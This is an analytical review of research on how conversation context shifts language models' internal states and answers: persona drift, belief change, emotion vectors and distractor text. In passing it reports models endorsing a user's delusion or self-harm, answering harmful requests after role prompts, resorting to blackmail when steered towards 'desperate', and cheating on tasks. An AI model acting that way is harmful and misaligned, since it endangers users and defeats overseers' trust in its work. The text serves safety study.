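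Simulated users are the weakest part of this design. People checked that the transcripts read naturally, and using three different AI users guards against the quirks of any one of them, but not against quirks they share, such as a readiness to escalate when told to play a troubled person. The averages for late turns include only conversations that lasted that long, so a falling curve could partly reflect which conversations kept going. All three models studied were mid-sized open-weight models running without step-by-step reasoning, and none was among the most capable available when the paper came out.

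The finding on coding also needs qualifying, because 15 turns is very short for a coding agent. *ContextEcho* (2026) tests for persona drift at 12 points in a 9,643-step agent session and extends the comparison to 23 models from 10 organisations. Some models drifted substantially, and neither model family nor level of reasoning predicted how much. The drift showed mainly in tone and in how the models described themselves. This doesn't necessarily make the code worse, but it does mean technical work doesn't keep every model at its default persona indefinitely.

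### Does the shift build up?

"Drift" suggests that each message pushes the model a little further from its default and that the model stays where the last push left it. Lu and colleagues have data that bear on this. For each model, they took 15,000 user messages, used a separate model to turn each one into a vector representing its meaning, and tried to predict the next reply's position on the Assistant Axis. The latest message predicted that position well, with an R² (the share of variation a prediction accounts for) of 0.53 to 0.77, but it predicted the change from the previous reply poorly, with an R² of 0.10.

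To see why this matters, let $p_t$ be the projection of reply t and $f(m_t)$ the effect of the message before it. Two simple possibilities are

$$p_t = p_{t-1} + f(m_t) \quad\text{(accumulation)} \qquad\qquad p_t = f(m_t) \quad\text{(no memory)}$$

Suppose a user sends three distressed messages, each with an effect of −2, and then asks for a spreadsheet formula, with an effect of +1. If the effects accumulate, the projections are −2, −4, −6 and −5, and the model is still far from its default while it writes the formula. If only the latest message matters, the projections are −2, −2, −2 and +1.

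If the effects of messages accumulated, the latest message should predict the change in position better than it predicts the position itself. In the results, it predicts the position better. If the position instead depended only on the latest message, the change would depend on both that message and the previous one. Even a message that predicts position well would then predict the change at most half as well if successive messages are unrelated, and worse if they are alike, as they usually are within a conversation. An R² of 0.10 for the change is therefore about what one would expect without accumulation. On this reading, the curves for therapy-like talk fall over the turns mostly because the simulated users' messages become more intense.

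This evidence against accumulation is good but not decisive. The messages came from all four kinds of conversation, so knowing whether a message is a coding question or a confession is probably enough to predict much of the difference in position. A late message also reflects what came before it, as Lu and colleagues point out. Its vector may therefore contain some information about the history it is supposed to exclude.

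A cleaner test keeps the last message fixed and varies what precedes it. Lampinen and colleagues' experiment does this, although they designed it for another purpose. The same question about chakras got opposite results with and without the chakras script, so the no-memory formula can't be strictly right. But the same script barely changed the result for the question about sound in a vacuum. If the conversation had pushed the model into a generally less factual state, the results for both questions should have worsened. Instead, earlier text seems to matter when it bears on the current question. That fits how these models work, since all they keep from earlier turns is what they computed from the text, and attention draws on it selectively.

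The shifts can also reverse quickly. In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, the user first told Qwen to act as an information broker who facilitates insider trading. Its projection dropped, and it answered several unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the projection climbed back into the default range. Qwen refused the next harmful request, for a fake passport, in only half of the repeated runs, so the return to the default range did not fully undo the effect of the first message.

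Lampinen and colleagues likewise found a partial recovery when they added one exchange to the end of the chakras script, in which the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions moved substantially back towards the correct side, but not all the way. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic facts shrank, although the model still answered about 95 percent of them correctly.

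*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) compares more systematically how much of a model's state carries over between turns. In conversations that stay on similar topics, carryover increases with the separation between the states in which a model shows a given behaviour and those in which it doesn't. When the topics are mixed, the states are just as separated, but carryover hardly increases with the separation, so a change of subject weakens the influence of earlier turns.

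The coding sessions in *ContextEcho* fit this pattern less well. Long agent sessions use compaction, in which software replaces most of the earlier text with a summary to save space. If the old text causes the drift, compaction should reduce it. Across 169 compactions in 57 sessions, the average change was −0.03, within the ±0.08 range that the study had set in advance as equivalent to no change. The summaries may preserve whatever in the old text causes the drift. Alternatively, the drift may come from simply being in a coding session, which would explain why some models drifted almost immediately and others only after tens of steps. A single anchoring message largely restored the usual assistant tone, so the change was not permanent here either.

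Conversation length may have one effect that does accumulate. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier work in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. That work studied personas assigned by a system prompt, and Lu and colleagues relay its explanation that the model attends less to the system prompt as the conversation grows. A vendor's instructions at the top of a conversation might weaken in the same way, even if no single message shifts the model.

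### From position to harmful answers

Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the default assistant predicts what a model does next. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 opening turns, then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful requests, such as how to run a successful ransomware attack. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the model went on to answer harmfully, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model.

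Squaring these figures shows that position accounts for 15 to 27 percent of the variation in the rate of harmful answers. Much of the rest depends on which character the model is playing. The angel and demon characters are about equally far from the default, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Replies near the assistant end very rarely preceded harmful answers, while replies far from it sometimes did.

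These openings came from explicit role prompts. A prompt to play a demon lowers the projection and also gives the model a reason to answer harmfully, so the correlation does not show that the lower projection itself causes harmful answers. It is also weak evidence about what happens when a user discusses a bereavement for an hour and then asks for help with a tax form. The test did not measure whether answers to ordinary requests got worse.

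The case studies come closer to natural drift. In one, the user becomes convinced that they have discovered a theory of AI sentience. Qwen hedges at first but later dismisses the family's worries and calls the user a pioneer. In another, a simulated user grows attached to Llama and then speaks of wanting to leave the world behind, and Llama endorses the idea. The projection on the Assistant Axis declined during both conversations. Given the same user messages with activation capping in place, the models replied more cautiously. This kind of intervention can link a shift to behaviour, although the researchers chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong.

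### Beliefs after a long read

Outsiders cannot measure projections in commercial models, but they can ask a model the same question before and after a long text. Geng, Chen and colleagues did this with six models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025). They measured stated beliefs by having the model choose between a statement and its opposite, and behaviour by having it choose actions or tools that imply a stance. "Belief" here means only these outputs.

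In between, the model debated a moral dilemma or a safety question with another model for ten rounds, or the other model tried to persuade it. In other runs, it read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure, or researched the figure online, and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. The table shows how often its stated belief changed.

| Model | After debate | After reading | After research |
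| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

The shifts in the debate column are the least worrying here, because the questions were ones on which models tend to disagree, the other side was arguing its case, and changing one's mind after an argument can be reasonable. Reading is closer to harmless text, and its effects are smaller and partly cancel out. GPT-5 changed 13.5 percent of its answers after reading, but the net movement was only 7.2 percentage points towards conservative answers after conservative texts and 1.4 points towards progressive answers after progressive texts. Many answers must have moved against the text or in no consistent direction, and some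 would probably have changed if the researchers had just asked twice. The net shift in stated beliefs towards the politics of the text, across the models, is better evidence of a real effect than the headline percentages.

Models sometimes changed more as they read more text. When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, their stated beliefs shifted in the first few rounds and then levelled off, but their choices of action kept changing throughout the conversation. Longer excerpts from conservative books generally produced larger shifts. Progressive books produced a shift early or not at all, perhaps because the models already leaned progressive and had less room to move.

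Geng and colleagues also tried to find out which sentences caused the shift. They blanked out up to 200 sentences closest in meaning to the survey question, but this did not consistently reduce the shift. They conclude that the text's overall framing matters more than specific information about the topic. This is plausible, but the test covered two models and ten questions, and a partisan book with 200 sentences missing is still recognisably partisan. It may cue the answers its author would give, much as the chakras script does.

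Geng and colleagues asked their questions right after the reading or debate, so it remains unknown how long the changes last or whether an unrelated task would erase them.

### Inside a production model

Anthropic has published measurements from inside its own commercial models, which help connect research on open-weight models to the products people use. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" or "desperate". For each word, they averaged the model's activations over the stories, then subtracted the average across all emotions to get a vector. The vectors track emotion concepts in the text, and the researchers don't claim that the model feels anything.

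Their main finding on drift is that these activations are mostly local. They reflect the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming words, and they change as soon as the speaker changes. On eight test prompts, the emotion values at the end of the user's message correlated at 0.59 with those in Claude's reply. The values at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, correlated at 0.87 with those in the reply. The activations there already reflect the tone of the coming answer, which may differ a lot from the user's.

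Earlier text still affects the model's internal states later in a conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues compared two messages in which a user says that a ten-year marriage has been either really hard or really good lately. Both messages then describe an anniversary party in identical words. The difference in internal states nearly disappeared in the early layers once the wording was the same, but in the late layers a small difference persisted through the party description. It became pronounced at the colon before the reply, where the earlier remark was useful for answering.

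The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state that would stay active whatever the character was talking about. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or discussed something else. It did well on held-out dialogues of the same kind, but the natural texts that it responded to most strongly had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data. The researchers suggest that a lasting state, if one exists, may be nonlinear or may be held in the stored results for earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it when needed. The second possibility would also explain the chakras questions.

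*World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats the story protocol using only averages of word vectors that don't change with context. These averages were enough to identify the emotion, even on new topics and in stories that never named it, because a sad story uses sad words throughout. Being able to read an emotion from a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model represents more than the kind of words on the page.

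This objection applies less to two of Anthropic's other results. When a user reports taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol instead of 1,000, activation along the "terrified" vector clearly rises in the late layers, even though only one digit has changed. Steering an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards "desperate" also made it more likely to resort to blackmail in a test scenario, while steering it towards "calm" made it less likely, so these vectors affect behaviour, at least when researchers amplify them directly.

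The best evidence that internal states build up slowly in a closed model comes from long agent tasks. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a run in which the model tried 847 times to get a command-line tool it needed to return output. Activation along the "frustrated" direction peaked within the first dozen or so failures, while "desperate" rose gradually and then fluctuated as the attempts became more unusual. "Sorry" rose towards the end as the model drafted its apology.

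Even this rise need not reflect a state that accumulates apart from the text. By the late attempts, the text contained hundreds of failures and code comments in which the model called its own efforts desperate, so a purely local measure would have risen too. In a second run, on a proof that was impossible as stated, "desperate" climbed through the failed attempts, dropped when the model settled for a trivial version of the problem, and spiked again when it briefly doubted that this would work.

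Anthropic also averaged activations over 40 examples of "answer thrashing", a rare fault in training in which the model keeps writing a different word from the one it is trying to give. Activations for negative emotions jumped at the first wrong word and stayed high until the model recovered, then returned to baseline. In some other transcripts, activation along the negative-emotion vectors rose before the model cheated on a task. The system card doesn't report how often that happens in normal use, or how often the same rise isn't followed by cheating.

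## Can a single harmless passage or phrase change later answers?

Conversations that shift a model substantially contain many messages, usually including the model's own replies, so it is hard to tell what caused the shift. An experimenter testing a single passage or phrase can change only that text and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

In June 2026, an amateur researcher reported on Reddit that one long, harmless text shifted the internal state of Google's Gemma-3-12B and changed its answers on unrelated subjects. OffSeq's *A Potential Alignment Vulnerability in LLMs*, an entry in a security company's threat database, reproduces the post in full. The researcher describes the work as exploratory and posted it on forums to ask for technical review, so it is best read as a preliminary report. It is still worth examining in detail because some of its weaknesses also appear in papers by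 professionals.

### Ten target texts and ten neutral ones

The project began when Claude seemed to answer ordinary questions differently after reading a long, dense, analytical text. The author could see only Claude's replies, so the observation is not evidence about its activations. The author has not published the conversations, so outsiders can't check the observation, though Anthropic can ask to see them.

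The measurements come from the base version of Gemma-3-12B, which has had no post-training, and the instruction-tuned version. In the main experiment, the model read one of ten "target" texts or one of ten neutral texts and then a question, for 410 prompts in all. One target text is an abstract discussion of how language models qualify their statements and stop short of firm conclusions, and one neutral text describes a day at a neighbourhood library.

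The direction δ is the average residual stream for the target group minus the average for the neutral group, both recorded just before the first token of the answer. The table shows how well projections onto δ separate the two groups.

| Measure | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalised gap | 0.593 | 0.868 |
| Ranking score | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Ranking score on held-out questions | 0.914 | 0.938 |

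The normalised gap is the distance between the two groups' average projections, relative to the variation within the groups. The ranking score is roughly the probability that a random target state lies further along δ than a random neutral one, so 0.5 is chance level. A score of 0.747 means about one pair in four is in the wrong order, so the groups overlap a lot. For the last row, the author built the direction without one of the questions and then tested it on that question. Unusually, the held-out scores are higher than the overall ones, probably because comparing states for a single question removes the variation between questions.

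### How much the separation shows

The texts do produce different activations, as in the first of the three claims from the opening section, but so would any two texts.

The second claim needs a meaningful direction and a shift larger than control texts produce. Here the direction is the main problem. Projecting the two group averages onto δ gives a gap of

$$\delta \cdot \bar{h}_{\text{target}} - \delta \cdot \bar{h}_{\text{neutral}} = |\delta|^2$$

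which is positive whenever the averages differ at all. Ten descriptions of libraries and ten other descriptions of libraries would also give a positive gap. With thousands of dimensions and only 20 passages, it could be a large one.

Holding out a question doesn't solve this, because the same 20 passages appear in both the data used to find the direction and the data used to test it. A direction that only picked out those particular passages would pass easily. Holding out passages would be a much better test, and the author lists new families of text as something still to try. Because the 410 prompts reuse the same 20 passages, the sample size for the effect of the reading is 20 rather than 410.

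In later control experiments, a coherent target text scored 0.913 units higher than a neutral text of the same length (p = 0.0023), so length alone doesn't explain the difference. The texts also differ in many other ways that this comparison doesn't control for.

The shuffled-text control looks more impressive than it is. Let T, S and N be the average activations after the target text, the same text with its sentences shuffled, and a neutral text. The author took the "order" difference, T − S, and removed its component along the "content" difference, S − N, leaving a vector o. The coherent text then scored 0.979 along o, and the shuffled text scored 0.007. But o was built at right angles to S − N, so S − N has zero projection on o. Since T − N is the sum of T − S and S − N, its projection on o is the full length of o. Measured from the neutral text and in units of that length, the coherent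 text has to score 1 and the shuffled text 0. Unless the scored texts were different from the ones used to build o, the results mostly follow from how o was defined. The experiment does show that sentence order affects the activations, but that was not in doubt.

The test would be more informative if it used a direction found from other data. If the target texts moved Gemma along the Assistant Axis or a direction known to control refusals, we could interpret the shift. For now, δ only indicates greater similarity to these ten texts.

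The third claim is about behaviour, and the post says it leaves open whether the internal shift causes the change in behaviour. Without a test that undoes the shift but keeps the text in place, the shift could just be a trace of what the model has read.

### The NATO question

In the post's most striking example, the instruction-tuned Gemma was asked why NATO expanded eastward despite alleged promises not to. After the target text, it generated a substantive 145-token answer that covered the difference between verbal assurances and binding commitments and the security concerns of Eastern European states. After the library text, it generated a refusal: "The text contains no information about NATO or the reasons for its expansion."

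The unusual answer is the one Gemma gave after the *neutral* passage, even though the result looks like the other passage loosening the model's caution. A long description of a library followed by a question resembles a reading-comprehension exercise, and Gemma treated the question as one about the passage. An essay on how models phrase their conclusions looks less like exam material, so after it Gemma answered as an assistant normally would. The author considers this explanation plausible too. A third answer, to the same question with no passage, would help show which text changed the answer.

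The answers to the other four political questions don't form a clear pattern. When asked about the war in Ukraine, Gemma answered only "Russia" after the library text, which again resembles an exam answer. After the target text, it gave a fuller answer with the same conclusion. Its criticism of Western double standards became somewhat more direct after the target text, but its answer about American elections became more balanced.

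Calling the questions unrelated is also a problem. Their subjects had nothing to do with the target text, but the author looked for directness and qualification in the answers, and those are what the text is about. A model that has just read about excessive hedging may hedge less for the same reason that a model that has read a sad story continues it sadly. I expect some effect of this kind is real, but five pairs of answers can't establish it.

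### One word at the end of a question

Larger studies with much smaller changes show how much of an effect can come from the test format. In one, *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added a single word to the end of each of 900 questions on science, arithmetic and general knowledge. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana"), or an insult at one of three levels of severity. They required seven models to answer in one token. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

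| Model | No added word | Polite | Random | Most toxic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 59.9 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.9 | 32.3 | 30.4 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.7 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.4 | 19.9 | 15.7 | 15.6 |

When Shimgekar and colleagues tested seven models, random words such as "banana" lowered accuracy more than the worst profanity in six of them and by nearly the same amount in the other. Hostility therefore can't be the main cause, although they emphasise toxicity and accuracy did fall as the insults got worse in four of the models.

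Profanity cut Gemini's accuracy by 20.5 percent relative to its baseline when it came at the end of the question, but by only 1.8 percent when it came in the middle. Nearly all of the larger drop came from arithmetic, where Gemini's score fell from 82 to 50 percent. A stray word at the end of the question may disrupt a model that has to give its answer in the next token.

When the models could answer freely, as they do in normal use, most of the effect disappeared. Gemini's accuracy fell from 79.4 percent to 77.5 with profanity and 77.7 with a random word. Only four of the 35 comparisons between adding a type of word and adding none were statistically significant, and two of these were for Qwen2.5 7B. So a rude word probably reduces the accuracy of a model like Gemini 2.5 Flash very little.

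The study also traced which internal features contributed to each answer in three small models. The researchers called the quarter of features whose activations varied least across the added words "core", and the quarter that varied most "variant". On the science questions, the variant features became 155 percent more active with random words and 163 percent more active with the worst profanity, while core features became less active. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the added words may redirect computation away from stable reasoning.

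This is somewhat circular, as the Gemma experiment was. The researchers chose the variant features because they vary with the added word, so that variation is unsurprising. The features' influence on the answer is better evidence because the researchers didn't use it to choose them. That influence rose on the science and arithmetic questions, but fell by 19 percent on general knowledge with random words.

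The most active features mainly represented the word itself. For instance, adding "banana" switched on a banana feature in Qwen3-1.7B, but the model got about 28 percent of questions right with or without random words. The researchers didn't alter any features to see whether the lost accuracy returned, so they have shown at most a correlation. They warn against reading the circuits as definitive causal explanations.

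### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

The best-known result on harmless phrases comes from *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025). The team searched for sentences that could be added to any math problem to make reasoning models get it wrong. They had one model rewrite problems until DeepSeek V3 answered incorrectly, which worked for 574 of 1,618 problems. About 20 percent of these also made the stronger DeepSeek R1 answer incorrectly. People then checked the rewrites, since many had changed the problem's meaning, and the team settled on three sentences that could follow any problem: a reminder to save a fifth of one's earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question asking whether the answer might be around 175.

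On 225 new problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5 to 4.5 percent, which is the source of the claim that such sentences triple the errors. But the 4.5 percent counts a failure if *any* of the three sentences produced one, so the model had three chances to fail. If R1 made errors at random 1.5 percent of the time, regardless of the added text, the chance of at least one error in three tries would be

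$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^3 \approx 4.4\%$$

For the second model, a smaller one trained on R1's outputs, the same calculation gives about 8.2 percent, and the reported figure is 8.0 percent. Errors cluster on hard problems, so chance alone would probably produce a somewhat lower figure than this calculation does. Even so, the combined figures are weak evidence that the sentences have any effect.

The results for single sentences are more informative. The question about 175 doubled R1's error rate, and the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7. The cat sentence left R1's error rate unchanged and multiplied the smaller model's by 1.24, although Rajeev and colleagues write in their abstract that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The question about 175 hints at a wrong answer, so it is relevant to the problem in a way the cat sentence isn't. R1's baseline error rate was 1.5 percent on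 225 problems, so doubling it adds three or four errors per run through the set.

The sentences also made some answers longer. Responses exceeded 1.5 times their usual length in 28 percent of cases for R1 and 26.4 percent for OpenAI's o1, though response lengths vary between runs anyway. This study covered only outputs.

Clauses that seem to belong to the problem do far more harm. If a problem about selling eggs mentions that five of them are smaller than average, a model may subtract five because the clause contains a number and is about the eggs. In earlier work, clauses like this lowered accuracy by up to 65 percent. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on Bangla problems and found that reasoning models lost 14 to 20 percentage points of accuracy, while a small Qwen model fell from 53.7 to 13.0 percent. The most harmful clauses gave quantities for people or objects related to the one in the question.

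Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked for where in Llama-3.3-70B such a clause causes errors. They first worked out how the model solves a normal problem. It appears to drop the names and story by layer 22 of 80, choose the operations by layer 36, add the numbers around layer 40, and compute the answer in the remaining layers.

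The evidence for the second stage comes from activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. They paired each problem that needs an extra step with a version of the same length that doesn't need it. At a chosen layer, they overwrote the harder problem's activations with those of the easier one, let the model finish, and measured how likely it was to give the harder problem's answer:

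$$\rho = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{hard}}}{\ell_{\text{easy}} - \ell_{\text{hard}}}$$

Each ℓ is the log-probability of that answer, so ρ = 0 means that the patch had no effect and ρ = 1 means that the model behaved as if it had been given the easier problem. ρ was 1.00 before layer 22 and 0.21 at layer 36, since by then the model had already extracted most of the information it used from the problem's text.

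Qu and Gomes then traced the failures caused by irrelevant clauses to the same stage, and to a small set of attention heads, the units in an attention block that each separately move information between positions. Some of these heads pushed the model towards the wrong sequence of operations, and others pushed against it. When they amplified the second group, with the irrelevant clause still in the prompt, the model solved about half (0.51) of the problems it had got wrong because of the clause. Switching off either group on problems without an irrelevant clause made accuracy collapse.

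This is much closer to the causal test that the Gemma experiment lacked, but amplifying helpful heads could compensate for the shift without reversing it. About half of the failures also remained. The collapse suggests that the heads do ordinary planning work, which the clause disrupts by adding something plausible to base a plan on. So the study explains how a model misreads a problem, but it isn't evidence that harmless text puts a model into a different general state that affects other tasks.

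### Unrelated documents and chats

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested on a larger scale how text unrelated to the task affects models' answers. They gave seven models questions from 11 datasets, either alone or with a random document, a random chat between another user and a chatbot, or a distractor that a language model had written for that question. The table gives average scores for four of the models.

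| Model | Question alone | Random document | Random chat | Tailored distractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |

The averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest scores, so a large drop on one dataset can pull down the whole average. With the random chat, Gemini's score on a customer-service task with tools fell from 74.8 to 40.0. Its scores also fell on hard science questions, from 84.4 to 72.0 percent with either kind of random text, and on competition mathematics, from 87.7 to 81.3 percent with a random document.

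So unrelated text can lower a capable model's accuracy by several points or more, which is better behavioural evidence than anything in the Gemma post. The four conditions don't separate the content of the added text from its length, so it's unclear how much of the loss comes from each.

Lee and colleagues go further and argue that random text can get past a model's guardrails and cause misalignment, but the figures they cite come from tailored distractors. On a test of social bias, those distractors lowered Gemini's score from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 33.7. With a random document, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0. Their results on questions about survival instinct give the claim some support. A random document lowered gpt-oss-120b's score there from 84.7 to 49.5, but DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 100, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

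The team also analysed attention, a step towards measuring internal states. Models attended disproportionately to the distractors, especially before wrong answers. This extra attention could be how the distractors cause errors. Alternatively, a model that fails to find an answer in the question may attend more to everything else.

Small changes in wording can also change medical advice. In 2025, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues added typos, extra spaces, and hesitant or dramatic phrasing to patients' messages without changing the clinical facts. GPT-4 and three other models became about 7 to 9 percent more likely to advise patients to manage the problem at home. A doctor might reasonably consider a patient's hesitation, but extra spaces should not affect treatment. The researchers examined only the models' recommendations, and the models are now old.

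### Tests on newer models

Models have improved quickly since most of this work was done, and newer studies have retested it only in part. Those studies all measured only outputs, and none exactly repeats the cat experiment or the random-document experiment.

Several recent models are stable under similar changes. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), GPT 5.2 scored 99 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98 to 99 percent after extra steps were inserted into a chain of reasoning, while the small Ministral 3B fell from 99 to 93 percent. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tests models on competition problems whose text layout has been scrambled in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost 3 percent on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 percent. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52 percent, but it refused most of the symbol-manipulation prompts, so its score partly reflects its willingness to do the task.

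A single relevant sentence can still change a recent model's answer. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives an example problem in which Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times as much, or 498 pounds. An added bracketed note gives Alex's recorded weight as 497. In ten attempts each, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the note's figure every time, GPT-5.5 nine times and Claude Opus 4.7 three times. All three models detected the contradiction but differed in how often they used the note's figure, which is closer to interpreting the user's request differently than to being distracted.

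I think irrelevant words and layout changes are now only a small problem for the best models on mathematics, though refusals are a notable exception. Nobody has shown that the problem is also small for long unrelated passages, or for tone and political directness, which have no answer key.

### One refused image in ChatGPT

One test of a deployed product found a much larger carry-over than any of these. In *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) ran 40 conversations by hand in the ChatGPT web interface in November 2025, when ChatGPT used GPT-5.1. In 30 of them, DeVilling uploaded a watermarked photo of a room from a property listing and asked ChatGPT to remove the white text. ChatGPT refused, and then refused to make a fresh image of the room. DeVilling next asked for four unrelated pictures, of a kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup. ChatGPT refused 116 of these 120 requests.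 In the ten control conversations, which began with the same four requests, it refused none of the 40.

The refusals applied only to images. ChatGPT wrote a mortgage calculator in Python in every conversation. The refusals didn't become rarer during the longest conversations, which lasted roughly ten minutes, but starting a new conversation restored image generation.

The effect is far too large to be chance, but the controls don't isolate its cause. The control conversations had no uploaded image, no request about copyright and no refusal, so any of these could be responsible. A control with an ordinary photo and a request for a permitted edit would have separated them. A request to remove a watermark also isn't strictly harmless text, although the later requests were harmless.

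DeVilling measured only outputs, and an outside user would see the same refusals whether they came from the model's activations or from separate software that doesn't affect them. After a violation, ChatGPT's service may set a flag that blocks all later images in the conversation. Or it may pass the whole conversation to a separate filter, which would then process the watermark request along with the coffee cup request. The four requests that succeeded, each in a different conversation, fit a filter with some randomness better than a strict flag. In 13 of the conversations, ChatGPT attributed the refusals to the earlier requests, but this could be a plausible guess, since a model has no reliable information about the software around it.

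## How does text produce these shifts, and can it do what steering does?

Earlier text can affect the next token only through attention, because every other step in a layer works on one position at a time. At the last position, each attention head computes a score $s_j$ for every position j up to its own. It turns the scores into weights and adds up vectors $u_j$, one for each position:

$$\text{output} = \sum_j w_j\,u_j \qquad\text{with}\qquad w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

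An attention head's weights sum to one, so a token can gain weight only if others lose some. If a passage about a library gets 30 percent of a head's weight as the model starts its answer, that passage supplies 30 percent of the mixture, whatever the question is about.

Researchers agree on this step but disagree about what attention has to carry forward for behaviour to change, and the competing explanations lead to different predictions.

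### Roles and tasks

A model trains on text by many kinds of writers, and it predicts the next word better if it infers who is writing. Post-training then makes the helpful assistant its default character. According to the role explanation, a conversation shifts the model because it contains evidence that a different character is speaking.

If the model is playing a role, scripts in which its own lines express a view should affect it more than stories on the same subject, and Lampinen and colleagues found this with Gemma. The scripts should also affect other things the character would do differently. For example, Gemma got more questions about its own identity wrong after the chakras script. Role-playing is a weaker explanation for changes on tasks that nearly any character would do the same way, such as long division.

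The task explanation is that the text changes what exercise the model thinks it is doing, rather than which character is speaking. Gemma-3-12B's answer to the NATO question after the library text is an example, if the model treated the prompt as a reading test. If this explanation is right, the prompt's layout should matter more than the passage's topic or tone, and adding a sentence after the passage that tells the model to answer from general knowledge should remove most of the effect. That sentence should do much less if the passage changed the character instead. Anyone with the Gemma prompts could easily test this.

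The two explanations overlap, since "opposite day" gives the assistant both a new task and a new role. In both explanations, the model infers a hidden task or role from the text and answers accordingly.

### Does a long text drown out the system prompt?

A vendor's system prompt is at the start of the context, and every message adds tokens that share the attention weight with it. If the system prompt has 200 tokens and every token has the same attention score, the prompt gets 20 percent of the weight after 800 tokens of conversation and 1 percent after 19,800.

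In a trained model the scores are not equal. If the system prompt's tokens score 5 points higher than the others, each counts $e^5 \approx 148$ times as much, and together they still get 60 percent of the weight after 19,800 tokens. In principle, then, training can offset the effect of length.

Fading instructions can't explain the shifts that Lu and colleagues found. The three models they tested had no system prompt, but still moved away from the default assistant in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. Fading instructions may still add to the problem in real products. If they do, any long text should weaken the instructions, whatever it is about, and repeating the system prompt at the end should restore them.

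Chat logs also provide evidence against length as a cause. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from the conversations of 19 people affected by harmful chats. The length of a conversation barely predicted whether the next reply would be undesirable (odds ratio 1.036, where 1 means no relationship). The share of undesirable content in the conversation so far predicted it much better (odds ratio 4.727).

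These are conversation records, not experiments. A person who keeps returning to the same delusion would produce a similar pattern even if the chatbot responded only to the latest message.

### The physicists' tipping point

Johnson and Huo, physicists at George Washington University, explain these shifts as small differences that grow through the layers until the model's behaviour reaches a tipping point. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* covers the version they published in *Patterns* on 8 October 2026.

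The theory has changed. Johnson and Huo's *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025) attributed the switch to attention spread too thin, which is close to fading instructions. But the 2026 preprints, such as *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), describe a competition between good and bad content. The latest of them, Huo and Johnson's *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), derives a threshold for a model with a finite number of layers.

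In the May 2026 version, C is the average activation over the conversation so far. B is the average for a set of desirable phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and D is the average for undesirable ones, such as "The Earth is flat". The formula depends mainly on

$$x = C \cdot (D - B)$$

which is a projection onto a difference in means, apart from scaling. If x is positive, the theory predicts undesirable content at once. If x is negative, the answer starts well but may still tip, because each phrase the model writes joins the context.

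The tipping point follows from the attention formula. Suppose the model has written n phrases like B. A simple head that reads from the latest one gives the original text a weight proportional to $e^{B \cdot C}$, and each of the n phrases a weight proportional to $e^{B \cdot B}$. The mixture begins to favour D when

$$e^{B \cdot C}\; C \cdot (D - B) + n\, e^{B \cdot B}\; B \cdot (D - B) = 0$$

and solving for n gives the formula in the preprint:

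$$n^* = \frac{C \cdot (D - B)}{B \cdot (B - D)}\; e^{B \cdot (C - B)}$$

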